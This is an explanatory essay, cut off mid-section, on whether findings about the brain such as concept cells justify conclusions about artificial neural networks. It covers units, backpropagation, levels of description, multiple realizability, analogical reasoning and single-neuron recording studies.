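# Arguing from the brain to artificial neural networks

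## Brains, artificial neural networks and the arguments that connect them

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of simple numerical units joined by adjustable weights, which a training procedure sets from data. The name comes from the brain, and people often argue from a finding about the brain to a conclusion about these programs. One such argument begins with neurons that respond to a single celebrity. The science writer Horgan, in *Machine Learning and the Platonic Ideal of Rocky*, describes a cell that responded to photographs of Bill Clinton, to drawings of him and to the letters of his name. Neuroscientists call a neuron of this sort a concept cell. The argument then runs:

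1. Some human neurons respond to one famous person.
2. The brain is a neural network.
3. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is also a neural network.
4. Therefore a language model must have units that respond to one famous person.

The conclusion may be true, but these premises do not establish it. Neurons also consume sugar and oxygen, and language models do not. Whether a property carries over depends on what the two systems have in common. Judging that requires knowing roughly what a neuron is, what a unit is, and why people describe both in the same terms.

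### Neurons and units

A neuron is a living cell with branching arms, called dendrites, that pick up chemical signals from other neurons. If the combined effect of these signals is strong enough, the cell produces a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down a long fibre called the axon. At the axon's far ends, the spike triggers the release of neurotransmitters, molecules that cross a small gap to the next cell and make it more or less likely to spike. The junction between the two cells is called a synapse. A human brain has 86 billion neurons and about 100 trillion connections, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025).

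Most other features vary from one type of neuron to the next. Some neurons excite their neighbours and others inhibit them. Some pass electrical current directly instead of releasing chemicals. A spike is all-or-none, but the rate of spiking can represent a quantity. Quanta Magazine describes a maggot neuron, with 130 inputs and 200 outputs, that fires more the further the animal's body stretches. Chemicals called neuromodulators act more slowly, spreading across whole regions and changing how circuits behave over seconds to minutes. Parts of a single cell can also have different jobs. *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (Farisco, Evers and Changeux, 2024) points out that in the pyramidal cells of the cortex, one set of dendrites handles signals from earlier stages of processing and another handles those coming back from later stages.

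A unit in an artificial network is a short calculation. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, set it out in two steps. The unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results, together with a constant called the bias. It then passes the total through a nonlinear function, meaning one whose graph is not a straight line:

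total = (weight 1 × input 1) + (weight 2 × input 2) + … + bias

output = f(total)

Suppose a unit has inputs of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2, weights of 0.8, −0.4 and 1.0, and a bias of −0.3. The total is 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5. A common choice for f is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−total)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Here it outputs about 0.62, which becomes an input to units in the next layer. The negative weight acts a little like an inhibitory synapse, since raising the second input from 0.5 to 2.0 lowers the output to about 0.48.

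The nonlinear step matters because a stack of weighted sums is equivalent to one weighted sum, however many layers it has. Nonlinear layers let a network do things that a direct connection from input to output cannot. Rumelhart and colleagues gave the example of detecting whether a row of ones and zeros is symmetrical about its middle. No single input is evidence of symmetry, so adding up the evidence from each input separately cannot detect it, but a network with only two units between input and output learned to do so.

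A unit therefore resembles a neuron in little more than combining many inputs into one output. Quanta Magazine reports that a modern deep network needs between five and eight layers of units to reach the complexity of one biological neuron. Counting units and neurons as the same kind of thing is therefore a large assumption.

### Training and representation

The weights start out as small random numbers, and training adjusts them. Rumelhart and colleagues described a method with a forward pass and a backward pass. In the forward pass, the network computes its outputs for an example, and the program measures the error, for instance as half the sum of the squared differences between actual and desired outputs. In the backward pass, called backpropagation, the program applies the chain rule of calculus layer by layer, from the output to the input, to find how much a small change in each weight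 would change the error. Gradient descent then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. If the unit above should have produced 1 instead of 0.62, one such adjustment (with a step size of 1) raises its first weight from 0.80 to about 0.89, changes the other weights and the bias by smaller or equal amounts, and raises the output to about 0.67. Training repeats this over many examples. In their 1986 paper, Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that the procedure in its current form was "not a plausible model of learning in brains". Whether brains do something related is a separate dispute.

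A small example shows most easily what the adjusted weights come to represent. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with 12 people in each. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", the network had to produce the right relatives. They trained it on 100 of the 104 possible facts, and it then got the remaining four right. The training facts didn't include anyone's generation or branch of the family, but some of the network's intermediate units came to track those features.

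The same family-tree network uses both of the coding schemes that matter for concept cells. In a local representation, each item has its own unit or units, used for nothing else. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls this the most straightforward scheme. The network's input layer is local, with one unit for Colin and one for each of the other 23 people. In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in representing many items. The next layer has only six units for all 24 people. One of them mainly separates the English from the Italians, and another marks a person's generation.

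### How the name arose

The shared name goes back to *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, by the neuropsychiatrist Warren McCulloch and the mathematician Walter Pitts (1943). Abraham traces the history of their collaboration in *(Physio)logical Circuits*. McCulloch and Pitts began from the statement that the nervous system is "a net of neurons" and simplified the neuron until they could do logic with it. In their calculus, a neuron either fires or does not. It fires when a fixed number of its excitatory synapses are active together, unless any inhibitory synapse is active. The only delay that counts is at the synapse, and the wiring never changes.

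Under these assumptions, a neuron's firing at a given moment can be treated as a statement that is true or false. A neuron with two inputs computes "and" if it needs both to fire, and "or" if either one is enough. The paper proved that nets of such neurons can realise any logical expression of a certain class, and that the behaviour of any net can be described in logical terms.

McCulloch and Pitts knew that learning alters real nervous systems, so they substituted a fictitious net with fixed connections that would behave equivalently. They wrote, "Neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation." They used the mathematics as a convenient way to reason about some properties of nerve nets and left the electrical and chemical facts to physiology.

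Later machine builders kept the vocabulary but changed the designs. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, which the US Navy unveiled in 1958, had nodes that people also called neurons, and it added adjustable weights, which the 1943 nets lacked. Rumelhart and colleagues wrote more cautiously of "neurone-like units". The phrase "neural network" therefore comes from a simplified theory of the nervous system, not from a comparison of finished networks with brains.

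Researchers still disagree about how to interpret the resemblance between brains and artificial neural networks. Jay McClelland, interviewed for Stanford University's *The Emergent Mind*, describes a neural network as a necessarily simplified model of the brain, meant to capture some of its important features. The systems neurobiologist Mac Shine told Quanta Magazine that today's networks differ from brains in so many ways that it makes more sense to see them as a different kind of information-processing object. These positions conflict less than they appear to, because a network can be a fair model of the brain in one respect and a very poor one in another. Whether it is adequate depends on how much detail is needed to answer the question being studied.

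### Levels of description

A level of description is the degree of detail at which someone describes a system. The usual scheme comes from the vision scientist David Marr (1982), who distinguished three levels in *The Philosophy and the Approach* and illustrated them with a supermarket cash register.

The most abstract level is what the machine computes and why. A cash register adds rather than multiplies because shoppers expect a bill to meet conditions that together define addition: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, paying for two piles separately should come to the same total, and returning an item should cancel its price. The middle level is the representation and the algorithm, for example decimal numerals and the schoolroom method of adding the rightmost digits and carrying. The lowest level is the physical device, which can be very different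 even when the algorithm is the same. A child with a pencil and a cash register with transistors may follow the same algorithm, and Marr mentions a working noughts-and-crosses machine built from wooden toy parts.

The levels constrain one another only loosely. Two machines can both add even if one uses binary numerals and the other decimal, and two machines that both use decimal numerals can be made of different materials. Similarly, a person and a program may both name the objects in a photograph, a similarity at the top level, but do so by different steps. Brains and networks obviously differ in physical make-up, but this alone proves little about the other two levels.

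Marr applied this to recordings from single neurons, and urged "extreme caution" in inferring algorithms and representations from them. He wrote that finding the grandmother cell, a hypothetical neuron that stands only for one's grandmother, would show that such a cell exists but would not explain why the brain has one or how to build one out of simpler cells. Neurophysiologists had already reported cells that responded to hands, but this had not enabled anyone to program a hand detector. The celebrity argument goes further, from the firing of a cell to how a brain represents people, and from there to how a different machine represents them.

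Researchers disagree about how far the lower levels can be ignored. Farisco and colleagues allow that a system's higher-level properties may not require all of its lower-level details. They also cite the philosopher Rosa Cao, who argues that a complex, integrated function such as consciousness constrains its physical substrate more tightly than a function that breaks up into simple, independent parts. Addition breaks up easily, but it is much less clear that every property people want to carry over from the brain does. The cash register therefore shows that a property can be independent of hardware, but not that any particular property of the brain is.

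### Four kinds of argument

Arguments from the brain to artificial networks differ in what they conclude, and different evidence settles them.

Some arguments, including the celebrity argument, conclude that networks share a property with the brain. The celebrity argument's conclusion is about what is inside a program, and people who have the program can read every weight and record every unit. That access doesn't guarantee understanding, though. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* observes that complete knowledge of ChatGPT's connections has brought no immediate or deep understanding of how it works.

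Others conclude that networks lack an ability, typically because they lack a feature of the brain that supports it. Srikanth Ramaswamy, who heads a neural circuits laboratory at Newcastle University, told Quanta Magazine in 2025 that artificial networks have "no way to reason" as a human brain does, and that adding biological detail would play a huge role in enabling them to do so. This inference is valid only if the ability requires the missing feature. It also depends on a testable definition of the ability and on fresh tests, because developers replace their models every few months.

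A third group of arguments holds that engineers should copy the brain's design. Hurt, in *AI and the Human Brain*, quotes the view that it is "no accident" that the most biologically inspired models have performed best. Convolutional networks, which identify objects in images by detecting edges first and larger shapes later, offer some support, since they borrow from studies of the visual cortex. The strongest counterexample is the transformer, the design that researchers introduced in 2017 and that underlies ChatGPT. The Transmitter calls transformers notably un-brain-like because they lack the recurrent connections of brain circuits and their central operation would be awkward to carry out with neurons. Farisco and colleagues defend a more modest version of the argument, treating the brain's mechanisms as a benchmark for work on artificial consciousness without claiming that a conscious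 machine would have to contain them.

The remaining arguments take a quantity measured in the brain and apply it to artificial networks. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and Quanta Magazine reports Ramaswamy's view that no neural network could ever do the same. Taking the brain's 100 trillion connections as the number of weights a network needs would be the same kind of argument. The figures for the brain may be sound, but applying them to a machine requires a conversion rule, and that rule is usually the problem. For energy, the magazine asks whether the brain's training should count as one lifetime of learning or hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Leo Kozachkov of IBM Research told the magazine that the field is still debating what the comparison is.

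A single finding can be used in several of these arguments. One might infer from concept cells that language models have similar units, that models without such units cannot grasp concepts, or that engineers should build such units into models. Each inference starts from the same recordings but needs different additional premises.

### Steps for judging an argument

The following steps apply to all four kinds of argument, though not every argument needs every step. They begin with the cheapest.

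1. Write the argument out as premises and a conclusion. Say which of the four kinds it is and at which level of description the conclusion lies. Then add the bridging premise, the claim that would let a finding about brains support a conclusion about artificial networks. People usually leave this premise unstated.
2. Check the brain evidence. Find out what the researchers recorded, from which cells and in whom, what they showed or asked the subjects, and how much of the claim goes beyond that.
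3. Ask what the evidence would mean if the brain's representation were distributed. A cell that responds to one celebrity in an experiment might also take part in representing things that the experimenters never showed.
4. Test the network itself. If the claim is about a property, look for it in the units and in their combinations, and check whether removing it changes what the network does. If the claim is about an ability, set a task that requires it.
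5. If the argument recommends a design, build the network with and without the borrowed feature and compare the two at equal cost. If it carries over a quantity, state the rule of conversion and work out how far the answer moves when the rule changes.

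## What follows from "the brain is a neural network"

The celebrity argument, like many arguments about planning, reasoning and consciousness, depends on calling both the brain and a language model a neural network. The shared label supports one conclusion, but a much weaker one than people usually draw.

### The argument in logical form

Let P stand for any property of the brain, such as having cells that respond to one celebrity or being able to plan. The argument starts from two premises:

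1. The brain is a neural network.
2. The brain has P.

If the brain is a neural network and has property P, then some neural network must have P. This inference is valid, but the brain alone is enough to make its conclusion true. It does not follow that all neural networks have P, that at least one artificial network has it, or that a particular language model does. Similarly, whales are mammals that live in the sea, so some mammals live in the sea, but it does not follow that cats do.

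The first premise also has two readings. If "neural network" has the narrow meaning of a program made of numerical units, the brain is not one. On the broad reading, the phrase covers anything with many simple elements that pass signals through adjustable connections. Brains and programs both qualify, but the category is so broad that we can infer very little from membership in it. An argument is invalid if it uses the broad meaning in its premises and the narrow one in its conclusion.

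A stronger conclusion needs a bridging premise. The simplest candidate is "every neural network has P", which makes the argument valid but the brain irrelevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) makes the same point about a form of argument in Aristotle: someone who already knows the general rule can apply it to the new case without looking at the old one. The brain can't establish the rule either. "If every neural network has P, then the brain has P; the brain has P; therefore every neural network has P" affirms the consequent, which is the fallacy of inferring A from "if A then B" and B.

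A determination rule is a better candidate. It lists the factors that determine whether a system has P, without specifying whether it does. The encyclopedia's example is a used car. If year, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history determine a car's value to a given buyer, two cars that match on all of them have the same value. Here the comparison is needed, because the rule alone doesn't give the second car's value. For the brain, the rule would have to list everything that determines whether a system has P, and the network would have to match the brain on every item. Such lists are rarely available. Medical researchers who test drugs on animals have a similar problem, since they don't know every attribute that might affect the result.

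### What the shared description leaves out

A description can be true of two systems and still omit whatever gives one of them P. The standard description of a unit is an example. Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need?*, point out that biological dendrites apply nonlinear functions to their inputs before the cell adds them up:

standard unit: output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

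neuron with nonlinear dendrites: output = f(w₁g₁(x₁) + w₂g₂(x₂) + …)

A biological neuron and an artificial unit both combine many inputs into one output, so they are the same at that level of description, but they have different abilities. Suppose a cell should respond to a signal x of middling strength and stay quiet when x is weak or strong. A standard unit with a logistic activation function can't do this with any weight and bias, because its output can only rise or only fall as x grows, depending on the sign of the weight. A dendrite that computes g(x) = 4x(1 − x) can do it on its own, because g is 0 when x is 0, rises to 1 when x is 0.5, and returns to 0 when x is 1. It would therefore be a mistake to infer that a unit can detect middling signals because a neuron can.

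Artificial *networks* can detect middling signals, and three units are enough. One unit has a weight of 40 and a bias of −10, so it switches on when x passes 0.25. Another has a weight of 40 and a bias of −30, so it switches on when x passes 0.75. A third unit subtracts the second output from the first, which gives roughly 1 when x is between the two thresholds and roughly 0 elsewhere. Anyone making an argument from the brain therefore has to make clear whether the conclusion is about single units, a whole network's internal workings or its behaviour.

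Dendrites are only one of the omissions. Fishman and Hancox-Li cite six minimum principles that O'Reilly proposed in 1998 for a biologically inspired network:

- biological plausibility
- distributed representations
- competition through inhibition, which limits how many neurons fire at once
- signals that travel in both directions
- learning from errors
- learning from information available locally at each connection

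Artificial networks at the time met two of these, distributed representations and learning from errors. Fishman and Hancox-Li judged in 2022 that little had changed.

Fishman and Hancox-Li were criticizing an argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with human-level ability across all kinds of task. They quote a popular textbook on deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, as saying that "the brain provides a proof by example that intelligent behavior is possible". That conclusion is valid, since the brain shows that some physical system can behave intelligently. The textbook then calls reverse engineering the brain a straightforward path to building intelligence. Fishman and Hancox-Li reply that the networks in use aren't close copies of the brain, so the inference from human brains to artificial networks is unwarranted for now. A list of differences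 can't establish more than that unless general intelligence requires one of the missing features, which they do not claim.

### Multiple realizability

Different physical systems can have the same ability, as with Marr's cash register and the child with a pencil. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls a cognitive kind or process multiply realizable if it has, or could have, more than one relevantly different physical basis. Its example is memory, which depends on the hippocampus in humans and on structures called mushroom bodies in bees. The philosopher Hilary Putnam introduced the idea in 1967 to oppose the theory that mental states are identical to brain states, as water is identical to H₂O. He argued that mammals, reptiles and molluscs can all feel hunger or pain, but are unlikely to share one kind of brain state when they do.

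If P is multiply realizable, a network could have it without having neurons. By the same reasoning, a network could do what a brain does in a different way. *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest and Martin, 2023) illustrates this with two identical-looking clocks, one with clockwork inside and the other with a microchip. Both tell the time, but nobody can learn how one works by opening the other. It would be a false analogy to argue that digital clocks need winding because clockwork clocks do. The celebrity argument has the same weakness. A person and a language model can both answer questions about Bill Clinton, but even if the person's brain uses concept cells to do it, the model may use patterns spread over thousands of units.

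How often nature realises one ability in several ways is disputed. *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization* (Polger and Shapiro, 2023) criticises the traditional argument that mental processes cannot be identical to brain processes because diverse physical systems can have the same mental processes. In one contested case, described in the Open Encyclopedia, experimenters rerouted the optic nerves of ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and the animals could apparently still see. Sceptics reply that the rerouted ferrets saw much worse than ordinary ones and that their auditory cortex had developed some of the anatomy of visual cortex.

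If the sceptics are right, matching abilities are some evidence of matching mechanisms, which would help arguments from the brain to artificial networks. But the ferret case gives only limited support, because both regions belonged to a ferret's brain and grew by the same biological processes, and an artificial network doesn't share that background. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* also describes a more radical version of the thesis, on which a single nervous system can realise the same mental state in different ways at different times. If that happens, a recording made on one day would not establish how the same brain realises that state later.

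### What universality results add

Two mathematical results seem to offer a shortcut. The first is the universal approximation theorem. It shows that a network with a layer of nonlinear units between input and output can match any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as we like, given enough units. The detector for middling signals shows why this works for a single input. Its output is a bump, high between 0.25 and 0.75 and low elsewhere. Many narrow bumps of different heights, side by side, can trace any continuous curve, and adding more improves the fit.

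The other result is that some recurrent networks, in which units feed signals back to one another, are Turing-complete under idealised assumptions such as unlimited numerical precision. A Turing-complete system can carry out any computation that a computer program can, given unlimited time and memory.

These results go further than the original argument, which allows that the brain might be the only neural network with P. Suppose that having P amounts to computing a function from inputs to outputs. If that function is continuous over a bounded range, or computable, then some artificial network could have P, at least approximately or under ideal conditions. This refutes the claim that no artificial network could ever have P.

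Suitable weights can exist without there being a practical way to find them. A combination lock has a setting that opens it, but someone turning the dials gets no sign of coming closer. The network may need an impractically large number of units, or gradient descent may settle on weights that work badly. Even weights that fit every training example may fail on new ones, because many different settings can fit the same examples. The family-tree network got its unseen facts right, but the universal approximation theorem gave no reason to expect this.

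Brette writes in *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt* that the networks of McCulloch and Pitts can implement any logical function, provided that someone chooses the right connections. He compares them to a disorganised pile of transistors, which could compute anything computable if someone wired it correctly, though nobody would call the pile a computer. Brette is arguing against the idea that brains are programmable, and his comparison also applies to artificial networks. Training sets their weights, but what a trained network can do depends on the weights it ended up with, not on the others it could have had.

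Universality also concerns only inputs and outputs. Two networks can compute the same function with quite different internal units, so universality does not support a claim that a network contains concept cells.

### An online dispute about symbols

These steps appear in a debate from 2022. In *My argument against AGI*, Veres (2022) tried to persuade the judges of an essay prize that expectations of human-level AI rested on a mistake. He wrote that advocates of deep learning expected it to outdo older AI, which manipulated symbols by explicit rules, because deep learning was based on a better model of cognition. In his paraphrase, they argued that the brain is a neural network, "so clearly neural networks are going to be better ...". The argument as he paraphrased it has no bridging premise.

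Veres attacked a supporting claim, that the success of deep learning shows that human thought doesn't work by symbols and rules. Networks had become good at writing correctly formed code in the programming language Python. By the same reasoning, their success would show that Python isn't a system of symbols and rules, but people designed it as one. He concluded that a network's success at a human task is no guide to how humans do it. The example supports the slightly weaker conclusion that success doesn't prove how humans do the task, though it could still be evidence.

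One commenter replied that the same reasoning would apply to the brain, which is also "just a bunch of neurons and some wet stuff" with no obvious system of symbols built in, yet produces human intelligence. The commenter asked Veres what difference between biological and artificial networks would allow only the biological ones to manipulate symbols.

Veres answered that he had never denied that groups of biological neurons could manipulate symbols, and he agreed that artificial networks could represent symbolic computations. He claimed that current networks do not learn to manipulate symbols by rules. He said a major difference was that the brain does not use backpropagation, but he did not explain why learning by backpropagation should prevent a network from acquiring this ability. He also accepted that too little was known about real neurons to explain how they manipulate symbols.

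The commenter soundly uses the brain, a neural network that manipulates symbols, to refute the claim that no neural network can. But this example doesn't establish whether a particular language model does so, or whether more training would help. Veres's final position, that current networks lack the ability, needs to be tested on those networks. Neither side offered experiments, and the thread is useful here only as an example of the reasoning.

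Another participant argued that engineers can match human performance without copying human thought. Veres agreed, citing chess programs, which search far more moves than a person could. But he thought a machine would have to share some of the mind's principles to have more general skills, such as finding the best explanation of an observation. This is the kind of bridging premise his opponents' argument lacked, though he uses it to support a negative conclusion. It also needs its own evidence.

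### From models to brains and back

Guest and Martin formalise mainly the reverse inference, from an artificial network to the brain. Neuroscientists often train a network, compare its activity with brain scans or its answers with human behaviour, and treat a good match as a sign that the network works as people do. In the version that Guest and Martin reconstruct, the argument runs:

1. If a model correlates with human behaviour or brain data, the model does what humans do.
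2. This model correlates with such data.
3. Therefore this model does what humans do.

The form is valid, but Guest and Martin argue that the first premise is false and that researchers don't really believe it. If it were true, a model that failed to do what humans do could not correlate with human data. But image-recognition networks that correlate with such data can mistake a panda for a gibbon after pixel changes that people can't see. Researchers usually respond that the network needs better training or design, and they don't withdraw the correlation.

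Guest and Martin propose reversing the premise to say that if a model does what humans do, then it correlates with human data. This is far more plausible, but it doesn't let us conclude from an observed correlation that the model does what humans do. That inference affirms the consequent, since something other than a shared mechanism could have produced the correlation, as with the clocks.

Inferences from brains to networks have the same gap. If two systems can produce the same behaviour by different means, knowing how one works is not enough to establish how the other does. But Guest and Martin acknowledge a limit to this objection in a footnote: "we do not advocate applying deductive inference rules to problems of induction". Most scientific reasoning is inductive, so the evidence supports a conclusion without guaranteeing it, as a valid deduction from true premises would. An argument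 can therefore be invalid as a deduction and still give good reason to believe its conclusion.

Guest and Martin add that the premises of probabilistic arguments must also fit how the world works. Adding "probably" to a bad bridging premise does not repair it. They also note that inference to the best explanation has the same logical form as affirming the consequent. Such an inference can be reasonable when there are good explanations to choose from, but they suspect that the study of brains and networks may not have them yet.

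### How far brain evidence can move a probability

A made-up example shows how a finding about the brain can support a conclusion about a network. Suppose the brain has a property P, and two explanations for it are equally likely at the start. Either P comes from a task that the brain and the network share, or it comes from the brain's biology.

| | P comes from the shared task | P comes from biology |
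|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability that the brain has P | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Probability that the network has P | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability after finding P in the brain | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Before anyone looks at the brain, the probability that the network has P is (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.50. Researchers then find P in the brain. This finding is three times as likely if P comes from the shared task as if it doesn't, so by Bayes' theorem the probability that P comes from the shared task rises to (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75. The probability that the network has P becomes (0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.70.

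The calculation assumes conditional independence, meaning that once we know which hypothesis is true, whether the brain has P gives no further information about whether the network has it. This assumption would fail if, for example, the shared task produced P only under an extra condition that the brain and the network either both met or both missed. Finding P in the brain would then be stronger evidence that the network has it too.

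The result also depends heavily on the assumed 0.3 chance that biology alone would give the brain P. If that chance were 0.9, the discovery would leave the network's probability at 0.50. If it were 1, the discovery would slightly lower the network's probability, to about 0.48. A property that biology would produce anyway is therefore poor evidence about networks, however well established it is in the brain.

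Suppose someone then tests the network directly, with a test that gives the right answer 95% of the time whether or not P is present. If the test finds no P, the probability that the network has P falls from 0.70 to about 0.11, compared with a fall from 0.50 to 0.05 without the brain evidence. If the test finds P, the probability rises to about 0.98, compared with 0.95 without the brain evidence. Either way, the direct test largely determines the final probability. In this example, the brain finding is only as informative as a test of the network that is right 70% of the time.

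The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to treating an analogy as evidence in this way because it is unclear whether a single statement can hold all the information in an analogical argument. In the example, the new evidence is only that the brain has P. The analogy is in the table's assumption that the same task would make P equally likely in both systems. We can't use Bayes' theorem to judge whether that assumption is reasonable.

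Many arguments by analogy aim only to show that an idea is worth testing, so they do not need to establish how probable it is. The encyclopedia gives an example from 1934, when the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that meperidine, a new compound chemically similar to morphine, made the tails of mice curve into an S. Until then, only morphine had been seen to do this. He conjectured that meperidine might also relieve pain, and tests on animals and people confirmed it.

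### What a good bridging premise needs

People often judge an analogy by counting similarities. John Stuart Mill suggested that if two things agree in nine of ten known properties, the chance that they agree in another is 0.9. But people don't agree on how to count properties. "Both have connections" could be one similarity or several, depending on who makes the list. A similarity can also count against the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, and present-day Mars resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But freezing temperatures make life harder, so the closer resemblance does not make present-day Mars the better candidate for life.

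The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a more useful approach in 1966. She set out an analogy as a table with one column for each system. Horizontal relations are the similarities and differences between the systems, and vertical relations are the connections among properties within one system. The celebrity argument might look like this:

| | Brain | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Known similarity | many elements with adjustable connections | many elements with adjustable connections |
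| Known similarity | can connect a person's name with facts about them | can connect a person's name with facts about them |
| Known difference | cells that spike; learning throughout life | numerical units; weights usually fixed after training |
| Property in question | cells that respond to one person | units that respond to one person? |

Hesse held that an analogy is acceptable only if the systems share observable features, those features are causally related to the property in question, and the systems are not known to differ in anything essential to that relation. According to the encyclopedia, all three conditions are too strict. The first rules out some good analogies in mathematics and physics that rest on shared structure rather than observable likeness. The second rules out Benjamin Franklin's prediction that metal points would attract lightning, because he had no causal account.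 He listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, where points were known to attract it, and proposed an experiment. As for the third, what counts as essential depends on the conclusion the analogy is meant to support.

Paul Bartha's account keeps the central idea but relaxes the conditions. It requires a prior association, meaning a clear connection in the first system between the known similarities and the property in question. The connection could be causal, statistical or mathematical. It also requires potential for generalisation, meaning some reason to think that the same connection could hold in the second system, with no known difference that would break it. For example, among rectangles with a fixed perimeter, the square has the largest area, so someone might guess that among boxes with a fixed surface area, the cube has the largest volume. On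 Bartha's account, the guess should be judged by whether everything used in the proof about rectangles has a counterpart in three dimensions, not by how much rectangles resemble boxes overall.

The celebrity table fails Bartha's first condition because nothing in the brain column explains how adjustable connections, or the ability to link names with facts, would lead to cells for individual people. A better bridging premise would supply that explanation. For example, such cells might develop in any system that has to recognise a person both from pictures and from a name. Researchers could test that premise, and it would apply more naturally to a network trained on captioned pictures than to one trained on text alone. Alternatively, the cells might help the brain store new memories quickly, in which case a language model whose weights stay fixed during use would differ from the brain in the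 relevant respect. The more general idea that training on the same task gives two systems similar internal features is also a bridging premise and needs its own evidence.

No formula picks out good bridging premises. The philosopher John Norton argues that facts about the particular systems, not a general rule, justify an analogy. Bartha (2020) agrees that there is no universal logic of analogy but still thinks general criteria are useful. For the celebrity argument, the first facts to establish are about the brain column, namely what the cells respond to and what the brain uses them for.

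## What recordings of concept cells show

The first premise of the celebrity argument is that some human neurons respond to one famous person. The evidence comes from people with epilepsy that drugs don't control. When non-invasive tests fail to show where a patient's seizures begin, surgeons may implant electrodes deep in the brain and leave them in for 7 to 10 days. During that time, some of these patients agree to look at pictures or listen to stories while researchers record their neurons.

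### How researchers record single neurons

Doctors choose the electrode sites for clinical reasons alone. Most of the recordings come from the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in each side of the brain that is important for memory and includes the hippocampus and the amygdala. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues used typical equipment in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* (2025). Each probe ended in a bundle of nine microwires, eight for recording and one as a reference.

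A microwire picks up spikes from several nearby neurons, so researchers use software to group the spikes by shape, a step called spike sorting. This works because one neuron's spikes look much alike on the same wire. Researchers then check whether each group could come from a single neuron. A neuron can't spike again for a moment after spiking, so a group with many spikes less than 3 milliseconds apart must contain spikes from several neurons. Neurophysiologists call every such group a unit, whether it comes from one neuron or several. "Cluster" is a safer word here, because artificial networks have units too.

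Sorting affects which neurons researchers find. Quanta Magazine's *Concept Cells Help Your Brain Abstract Information and Build Memories* (2025) reports that an algorithm by the neuroscientist Rodrigo Quian Quiroga detected neurons that fire too rarely for earlier methods to find.

A neuron that responds to few things will seem silent unless the patient happens to see one of them. Researchers therefore begin with a screening session of about 100 pictures, each shown several times. Rey and colleagues included celebrities, landmarks and the patient's relatives and friends, because familiar items tend to trigger responses. The researchers then return with new pictures, or a new task, based on the pictures that triggered responses. They analyse the results quickly because recording conditions can change within hours and the same neuron may be lost.

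This procedure is efficient, but it yields a biased sample, since most of the published examples involve things the patients already knew well. There is also no healthy comparison group, because doctors implant these electrodes only for medical reasons.

### The 2005 study

Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from eight patients in 21 sessions. The patients saw each picture six times, for one second each time, and pressed a key to indicate whether it contained a human face, an easy task meant only to hold their attention. The screening sessions used an average of 94 pictures. Later sessions used an average of 89, with three to eight different pictures of each person or thing that had triggered a response, mixed with single pictures of other things.

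The researchers counted each cluster's spikes from 300 to 1,000 milliseconds after a picture appeared. They classed the cluster as responding to the picture if its median count over the six showings was at least two and exceeded the average before the picture by five standard deviations. Weak responses would fail this strict test.

The researchers next tested whether a cluster responded to a person or only to a particular photograph. They used a score that can be read as the probability that a randomly chosen picture of the person triggers more spikes than a randomly chosen picture of something else. A score of 1 means that every picture of the person triggered more spikes than every picture of something else, and 0.5 is what guessing would give. They called a cluster invariant if its score was higher than the scores for 99 random groups of pictures.

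| Result | Clusters | Share of all clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 993 | 100% |
| Responded to at least one picture | 132 | 13% |
| Invariant to a person or thing | 51 | 5% |
| Responded to a person or thing and to its written name | 8 | 0.8% |

Of the 51 invariant clusters, 38 responded to people, six to landmarks, five to animals and two to food. Their median score was 0.94. Only 30 were single neurons, and the other 21 were mixtures of neurons. Eight of the 51 responded to two different people or things. The researchers tested names in 18 of the 21 sessions, so the figure for names may be slightly low.

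The best-known neuron was in one patient's left hippocampus. The patient saw 87 pictures, including seven of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own. The neuron responded to all seven, with about five spikes each time, and was nearly silent otherwise. It did not respond to pictures of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt, which counts against calling it a simple Aniston detector.

A neuron in another patient's right hippocampus responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to the written words "Halle Berry". It also responded to pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, a role she had recently played, but not to pictures of someone else as Catwoman. A face, a costume and a string of letters share no simple visual feature, so this is much better evidence for an abstract response than a response to seven photographs of the same face.

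In a third case, one cluster responded to pictures of the Sydney Opera House, to the words "Sydney Opera" and to pictures of the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the Sydney Opera House. The response therefore matched what the patient believed the building to be. But this cluster was a mixture of several neurons, so different cells could have responded to the different pictures.

### Names, associations and voluntary control

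Quian Quiroga's group later added spoken names to the stimuli. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes their report of a hippocampal neuron that responded to three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name. It responded more weakly to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. Another neuron, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, responded to pictures of Saddam Hussein and to his written and spoken name, and to nothing else in the set.

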